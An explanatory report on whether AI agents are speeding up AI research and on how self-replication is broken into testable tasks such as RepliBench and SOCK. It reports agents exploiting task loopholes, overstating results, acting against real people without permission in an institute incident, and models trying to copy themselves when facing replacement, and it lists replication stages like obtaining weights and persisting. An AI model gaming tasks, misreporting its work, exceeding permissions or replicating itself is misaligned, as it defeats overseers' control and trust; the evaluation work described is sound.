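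Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a version in which shallow improvements are less useful, because it measures how many training steps the model needs instead of how many seconds. Making the code run faster doesn't improve the score, so agents have to make the model learn more from each step. Most of the successful changes improve the optimiser. Agents work without internet access, starting from a method that needs 3,290 steps and knowing that a better one exists. The latest claimed record in the public contest is 2,600 steps. No agent found a fundamentally new method, but two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, did far better than the others.

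Fable 5 also stood out in a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, in the shortest time. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the best existing solution took 1.98 seconds on a single GPU. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the experimenters gave them an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. Fable 5 started from the record and beat it, although it also exploited loopholes in the task. A small improvement on a record is better evidence of research skill than a large gain over slow code.

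### Tasks from a company's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well agents do work that OpenAI's researchers delegate to them. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Real work is a better sample of what research requires than a set of contest problems, but the mix of tasks is not controlled. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. The figures could rise because researchers had learned which jobs agents do well, or could understate progress if researchers had started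 to delegate harder jobs.

Success depends a great deal on the kind of work:

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and cover August to October 2026. The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, even though agents do well on programming benchmarks. Software that serves a finished model to millions of users has to work with many other systems, and an agent can't always tell from a quick test whether it has broken something. TechRadar also mentions that work that looks finished often contains mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

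OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the main, most expensive stage of training) attributed every central idea to a person, though AI had helped to implement the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex had suggested a change. For both models, the safety monitoring researchers and those responsible for post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves) attributed all the ideas they named to people.

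These recollections come from a small number of employees, and it is hard to say who had an idea that came out of a long conversation. They are still some of the most direct evidence available about the part of research that benchmarks tend to leave out.

### Finding a method

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

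Anthropic measured success between two fixed points. The lower one was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the upper one was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method closes:

share of gap closed = (score − lower point) / (upper point − lower point)

Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 combined hours of work. That is around ten times the hours two people work in a week, though agents can complete them much faster. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the agents could score every idea they tried.

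Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, got a very different result from a similar task. Its test, InnovationEval, measures whether an agent can discover a training method as good as one people recently published, without having seen the published method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, which Epoch based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes.

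Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. They had to develop a new post-training method and improve on a strong existing one. The task covers the whole research process, from having an idea to implementing it, analysing the results and deciding whether to continue.

Only Sol achieved a real improvement. On a generous reading, its method delivered 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the parts of Sol's work that the task allowed. The lower figure is more useful for judging research progress, because anyone with extra training time could also spend it on the old method. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying techniques it already knew.

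Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and in their write-ups they overstated how good and original their results were. Epoch's staff had to check everything, which adds to the time that research with such agents takes.

The low scores came from trouble implementing ideas as well as from a lack of them. PaperBench measures the first kind of difficulty. By the time Epoch finished its report, developers had released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, apparently from memory, but still did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still did not match the published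 result.

Epoch's comparison is hard for the agents because it measures them against a published success. Researchers also try many ideas that they never publish, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good as SDPO. The test shows that these agents could not produce one particular success on demand. Because it does not include people starting from the same point, it gives less idea of how the agents compare with an average researcher.

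### Answering an open question

In InnovationEval the agent still knows which score it has to raise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a July 2026 study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues, mainly at Princeton University, gave agents no such target. They asked the people who wrote two unpublished papers for their main research questions, gave each question to an agent, and later had the same people review the agent's paper. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without access to its results. Since the papers were not public, the agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

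The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and the team did another run with GPT-5.6 Sol to check the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra GPU credits and full web access. The authors had submitted their own papers to NeurIPS, another leading conference, and graded the agents' papers as they would any submission. One paper received 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject), according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

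Conferences of this kind reject most submissions, so a rejection alone would not mean much, but these two scores are at the bottom of the scale. The reviewers criticised weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and prose so full of qualifications that they could hardly tell what the agent had done. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

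Without help, the agents read the literature, set up the GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a formatted paper. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs and found that the agents' problems were mostly with judgement. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

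The agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. The team had told them to have AI tools review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the same objections that the human reviewers made later. One paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Neither agent ran out of resources. They spent only about $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

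A better scaffold might fix some of these failures. A scaffold that keeps prompting the model, as AIDE does, could make a research agent use its whole budget. It is less clear what kind of scaffold would help an agent recognise that a promising idea deserves better data.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method has weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and people who have spent months on one approach may judge a different one harshly. With only two questions, the study can't give a success rate, but it describes in detail how capable agents fail, which a benchmark score can't show.

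### How firm the contrast is

Agents have had their most impressive results on tasks where they could measure every attempt, such as Anthropic's training code and its supervision problem. They did worst where they had to judge for themselves what was worth pursuing. These results don't prove that AI can do any research that comes with a metric, or that it can't do the rest.

Agents need more than a clear metric to make large gains. InnovationEval and the NanoGPT speedrun both have clear metrics, but agents have made only modest progress on them. In both cases, people had already found the easier improvements. A metric lets an agent try hundreds of variations and keep whatever works, so the agent does well when a fairly ordinary change brings a large gain. When no such change is left, it needs a better idea.

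The tests also use different models, budgets, problems and standards of comparison, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a metric. A stronger experiment would give the same agents the same problem both with and without a score to aim at. The evidence on open-ended research is especially thin because it rests on one training method and two research questions. For problems with a score, METR warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to contribute to the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

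There are also signs that the weaker abilities are improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where one of its researchers had made a poor choice. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, although it depends on one Claude model's assessment of another.

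The contrast therefore describes the models of mid-2026 reasonably well, but it may not be a permanent limit. Owen and Bye, who consider AI far from automating AI research, also write that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. People at OpenAI still come up with most of the central ideas, but one researcher there told the company he had no confidence that this would last long.

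## Why skill at machine-learning engineering is seen as a step towards self-improvement

An AI system can start the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement by doing routine engineering work, such as programming, debugging and running experiments, even if it doesn't come up with new training methods. This work can get researchers their results sooner, which can help them finish the next model sooner.

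The argument can fail at several points. Agents that do well on benchmarks may struggle with a company's real work. Even if they can do it, research may still have to wait for something they can't speed up. Faster research may bring diminishing gains, and a better model may only be better at the tasks that agents already did. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure whether agents can do the work. The later steps depend on how research effort turns into better models, which economists have studied with simple formulas and METR has studied inside Anthropic.

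### How much faster research can go

The formula for the speed-up of a single project, 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), also applies to a company's research as a whole. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster (f = 0.6 and s = 10), the research goes about 2.2 times as fast. The other 40% takes as long as before, and now makes up 87% of the total time.

If AI became a hundred times faster at the same 60% of the work, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.46, and it could never exceed 2.5 however fast AI got. If AI stayed ten times faster but could help with 90% of the work, the overall speed-up would be about 5.3. Once agents are fast, taking on new kinds of work matters more than getting even faster at the old ones. A result like Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of training code is therefore weaker evidence of faster research than an agent's success at an open-ended project would be.

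Choosing ideas may be one of the last kinds of work that agents take on. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind their recent models. Faster engineering doesn't make a poor idea better, but it lets researchers try more ideas, so they don't need to choose as carefully.

That only works if they have the chips to test the extra ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple version of a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

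speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Under this function, ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes four times the labour. The function puts no upper limit on the speedup from adding labour, which may be too generous. The value of some ideas only becomes clear in a large training run, yet the function implies that a company could make up for having almost no chips by hiring enough researchers.

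For AI to speed up its own improvement, faster research must also produce better models sooner. A model's abilities depend on training computing power as well as algorithms, and better algorithms do not speed up the construction of data centres. If algorithms and computing power have each contributed half of the growth in capabilities, an AI that doubles the pace of algorithmic progress would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, assuming computing power grows as before.

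### When the loop sustains itself

If AI doubled the speed of research and then had no further effect, progress would be faster than before but would not keep accelerating. AI research alone could sustain the acceleration only if each improvement brought the next one sooner, even as good ideas became harder to find.

Whether it does depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of the total research effort so far yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful work that AI systems do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. After one doubling of total effort, the software is 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips do research 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one did. Therefore:

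time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − r)

If the first doubling of research effort takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| Returns to research effort | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Growth therefore speeds up if and only if *r* exceeds 1. If *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. The practical importance of the speed-up depends on how far AI improves before then.

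The estimates that Chan, Winter and colleagues cite, from 1.2 to 1.9, all meet the condition. But the table assumes that research depends only on AI labour. If it depends equally on a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's version, an AI workforce that becomes 2^r times as productive makes research only 2^(r/2) times as fast. *r* then has to exceed 2, and none of the estimates is that high. The true threshold may lie between these two cases, because more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

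The condition also assumes that AI has taken over all of the research. As long as people do part of it, better software doesn't speed up their part, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) modelled how AI may accelerate AI research and found that the feedback is currently too weak for the acceleration to sustain itself. METR published a note on the paper by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in July 2026.

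Their finding doesn't rule out a large speed-up, since AI could double the pace of progress without setting off a loop. It could also go out of date as AI takes over more of the work, and it came before METR's researchers had seen what was happening inside Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

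The METR team had access to much more than benchmark results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the team's list of what it had access to, which includes records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, the computing power used in training, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and data crediting progress to particular staff members. The team also held about 15 interviews.

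The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original, from Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score, so that models released years apart can be compared. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR's data for this result included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed its higher figure to including new models that Anthropic had not yet released. People who can see only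 the released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR's overall judgement was less precise than the index. METR thought Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a benchmark can grade.

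METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives part of the reasoning, which is that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thought such causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

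The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled, AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace. If the pace is really only 1.3 times what it was, AI adds about 0.24 times the old pace, which would be useful to a company but far less alarming.

People still directed the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction. This fits the bottleneck formula, in which AI can speed up a large share of the work without doing any of it alone.

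METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or algorithmic improvements. It found no significant obstacle, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in the result.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether important findings depended on it. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, as Cotra points out, the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Readers can examine the change in benchmark scores themselves, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about its cause, and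 METR considers this far from ideal.

### Doubts about the estimate

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the scores, which is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. As possible explanations, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of data matters a great deal because an acceleration of 1.1 would need little explanation.

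A change in the models could also look like a change in the pace of research. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and shows that the scores fit a large jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay accepts that a jump alone can't explain the data, so this objection reduces the apparent acceleration but doesn't eliminate it. METR's finding about training computing power is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply started to train bigger models faster, but readers cannot check the data behind this finding.

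Progress has also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures that capabilities had sped up relative to a steady trend from 2023. The likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A comparable discovery by people in late 2025 could have caused some of the change at Anthropic.

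METR gives other reasons its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. The index includes only tasks with checkable answers, and models may have improved less at other tasks. But the estimate could also be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if the index does not capture some of the models' effects on real work.

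Prior expectations do not seem to have pushed METR towards a high figure. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Todd also thought, in the earlier essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

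METR's independence has limits, though. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

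McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible, but either could justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business. He said the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

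### What a doubled pace would require

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates their speedup by working backwards from the result.

She begins with algorithms. Because training computing power has not grown any faster than before, algorithmic progress has to account for the whole increase. If algorithms used to contribute half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast:

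(2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3

If they used to contribute two-thirds, the answer is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration.

In her version of the Cobb-Douglas function, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour if computing power for experiments doesn't increase.

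Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Suppose a company's research workforce once had to double every year to keep progress steady. To maintain twice the pace, it would have to double every six months. If hiring still supplies only one doubling a year, AI has to supply the other, so the help researchers get from AI must double every year. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, AI may need to multiply researchers' labour by about 10.

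Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way and have to divide work that is hard to divide.

The bottleneck formula implies that for researchers to work ten times as fast overall, AI would have to speed up tasks that used to take at least 90% of their time, even if it did those tasks instantly. It would have to help with reading, discussion and decisions as well as programming. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that agents write most of the code.

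The result also depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and algorithms used to contribute half of it, algorithms need to improve 1.6 times as fast. By the same reasoning, this takes about 2.6 times the labour, before allowing for diminishing returns. METR considers both 1.3 and 2 plausible, so the same evidence could mean that AI is a good assistant to researchers or that it has changed almost everything they do.

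Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. For that to happen, the feedback must become strong enough to sustain itself. A doubled pace over one year does not show that it has, because a single large boost to research from AI would produce much the same progress over so short a period.

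### Measuring automation directly

Data on how AI companies work could help to settle how much AI speeds up their researchers. Such data is needed more now that benchmarks have become less useful. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

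By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, as METR (2026) noted in a review of the company's risk report. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR replied that the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing too poor to provide much evidence about risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

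Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI multiplied their output have since risen from about 4 in the company's March poll to about 6 for Mythos 5 and, by October, about 12 for its most capable internal model. The last figure is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, which she finds surprising.

The agreement adds little to her case. The latest figures come from informal Slack polls of employees, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Employees may also count the time it would have taken to write everything by hand, including work nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

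In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

A controlled trial can avoid this problem by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and recording how long they take. METR's trial with models from early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced open-source programmers down. Later data suggested that newer models sped programmers up. But METR (2026) reported in February that the method had become unreliable, because programmers were less willing to work without AI as it improved, and some refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. The true benefit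 was probably larger than the results suggested.

Records of finished work, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that contributors at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) combined this figure with standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, but agents can easily produce verbose, unnecessary code.

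Anthropic's R&D Automation Index bears more directly on the argument about self-improvement because it covers the company's research work, not just its code. The share of that work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A benchmark could not have shown this, since an agent may pass a test long before anyone trusts it with the corresponding job. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the index and found near-complete automation plausible by the end of 2027.

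The index is still difficult to use for forecasting. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in the models could affect the ratings as well as the work. The tasks that Claude leads may also be easier or less important than the rest. If AI sped up only the 26% of the work that it leads, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast, even if that part took no time. Any larger speed-up would have to come partly from work that people lead, and a count of the tasks that Claude leads does not measure how much AI helps with that work.

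Data from other companies supports a more cautious view. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based forecasts with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. The forecasts predict how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the comparison doesn't refute METR's estimate. It does suggest that the pace of progress on benchmarks could double without real research keeping up.

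Companies also decide which of these measurements to publish. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

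METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputes only whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez points out that faster research leaves people less time to check that each new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

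## How self-replication is divided into testable tasks

Evaluators usually test parts of self-replication separately, such as renting a server or getting a model to run on one, because they might be unable to switch off the copy if an agent completed the whole process. Unlike a test of machine-learning engineering, which leaves a trained model or a file of predictions on the evaluators' own machine, a full test of self-replication would leave an AI system running on somebody else's computer, paid for with money that the system had earned or stolen.

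The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models, under test conditions that included open internet access and fewer safety filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents' task was to solve the challenge. If they had been trying to copy themselves instead, shutting down the institute's own machines might not have stopped them.

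Testing the parts separately also shows which abilities an agent has and which it lacks. An agent fails a test of the whole sequence if it can't do even one part, and the failure alone doesn't show how close it came.

A missing ability rules out replication only if every form of replication requires it. An agent that runs on a company's secret model has to obtain the weights before it can copy itself, but anyone can download the weights of an open model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a set of open weights to install on another machine. Most of the successful agents copied the files across, but some realized the same weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them instead. An agent that had failed a test of copying the files could still have replicated by downloading them.

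### The twelve tasks of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents for their 2023 report, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest could write out its reasoning and run commands. The other three could also browse the web and hand parts of a job to subagents, which were copies of the model with empty context windows. Each agent attempted each of the twelve tasks once, and a person graded the result as complete, partially complete or not complete.

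The easiest tasks included finding a password among the files on a machine and looking up a number on Wikipedia. Others were to set up a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service, and find the email addresses of a company's new employees. Several tasks closer to replication itself required the agent to install an open language model on a rented server, write a new language-model agent, or make sure its own software would restart after a crash. The team considered two tasks nearly as hard as autonomous replication and adaptation. One was the fine-tuning task, and the other was to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the team intercepted any messages.

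No task required an agent to earn money, although the team's definition includes this. The agents often failed to open accounts with online services, so the team supplied accounts for most tasks. Otherwise, this weakness could have stopped the agents early in many tasks and hidden whether they could do the later steps. Scores would then have jumped as soon as a new model learned to open accounts, even if it had improved at nothing else. But when evaluators supply the result of a hard step, success is weaker evidence that the agent could do the whole job.

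The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up in longer tasks. In one attempt at the email task, which took more than a hundred actions, an agent asked for research on the student without mentioning the university. It received research on a different person with the same name and used it to personalise its message. It then made an unconvincing imitation of the university's login page and failed to put it online, because a security check stopped it at one hosting company and it kept clicking on the wrong part of another's site.

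When the Claude agent tried to make its software restart automatically, it guessed where the software was instead of looking, so its solution would not have worked. While testing the solution, it ran a command that would have shut down its own scaffold and ended its run if the real scaffold had been on that machine.

These results come from a single attempt at each task, so the team could not estimate how reliably an agent would succeed. People supervised the agents closely, approving every action they took in a web browser and simulating some of the consequences. Performance could also change without a larger model. For example, the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, which had received less fine-tuning to make it helpful and harmless. None of that fine-tuning was meant to improve replication.

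### The four areas of RepliBench

RepliBench, a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four areas. An agent has to obtain resources, meaning money and computing power. It has to obtain its own model's weights, a step that Kinniment and colleagues had deliberately left out. It then has to deploy the weights and the software that runs them onto other computers. Finally, it has to keep its access to those computers so that the copy can persist. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

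The four areas contain 20 task families (groups of related tasks). In an early result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, according to a summary by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities.

The institute's later scores cover 11 of the 20 tasks and are average success rates over ten runs of each task. They rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. The scores are not very precise because they cover so few tasks. By the institute's formula, the standard error of a 60% score could be as large as about 15 percentage points if models always solved some tasks and never solved others. Even so, the increase is too large to be due to chance.

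In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. These results cover only models released up to October 2025.

The institute doesn't publish the details of its riskiest tasks because they could be misused, but it describes all of them as simplified versions of what an agent would have to do in reality. It tests the abilities one at a time in controlled environments.

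This simplification may make the early stages look easier than they are. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but Bengio and colleagues doubted that models of that time could reliably get past real providers' identity checks. A simulated provider may be a much weaker obstacle than a real one, whereas setting up a model on a server is much the same job in a test as outside it.

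The AI Security Institute also reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This may depend on the situation, since Air and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which some models tried to copy themselves, for example after learning that a new model would replace them.

### Dividing replication by difficulty

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) divides replication by difficulty instead of by stage, using two scales from 0 to 5. The first describes how far an agent can spread, from copying a file within one folder to managing copies across many systems. The second describes how well a copy persists, from stopping when the original stops to surviving in a computer's hardware.

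Eight models each attempted five tasks and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts (65%). This is close to the best RepliBench scores, but these tasks are much easier. None of them goes above level 2 on either scale, so the results cannot show whether any model could reach level 3. The researchers left obtaining money and computing power out of the test because they found it too complex to simulate.

The agents also copied only their code, not the weights of the models they ran on. Each test machine had about 1 GB of disk space, far too little to hold the weights. A copy made in this test would still depend on a model running on the developer's computers, and the developer could stop it by withdrawing access.

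The benchmark's overall score is also hard to interpret because it rewards speed and low use of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. The number of tasks passed is more relevant to the risk, because slow replication still produces a copy.

### What a score over ten attempts can hide

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on RepliBench sounds as if the model could do most of the tasks more often than not. But pass@10 requires only one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10. A pass@10 of 50% therefore requires:

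p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

Without the single-attempt results, a pass@10 of 50% could mean an average success rate per attempt of anywhere from 6.7% to 50%. The rate would be 6.7% if the model had the same chance of solving every task in a family, and 50% if it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half. The institute's later figure of 60% is an average over single attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier result.

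Which measure is more useful depends on whether the agent can try again after failing. An agent that fails to open an account with one cloud provider can try another, so its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts may be the right measure. The single-attempt rate matters more for a task like copying the developer's weights, where an agent that sets off an alarm may never get a second attempt.

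### From the parts to the whole

Suppose that replication takes five steps, that an agent has a 60% chance of completing each one, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the others. The chance of completing all five is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6^5 ≈ 0.078

The agent would complete all five steps about 8% of the time. To complete them 60% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 90% of the time. This shows how an agent that passes most of the separate tests could still fail at the whole sequence nearly every time. The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often the models of 2025 could replicate, because RepliBench's 11 tasks are not five steps in a row.

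The result changes quickly if the agent can notice a failure and try the step again:

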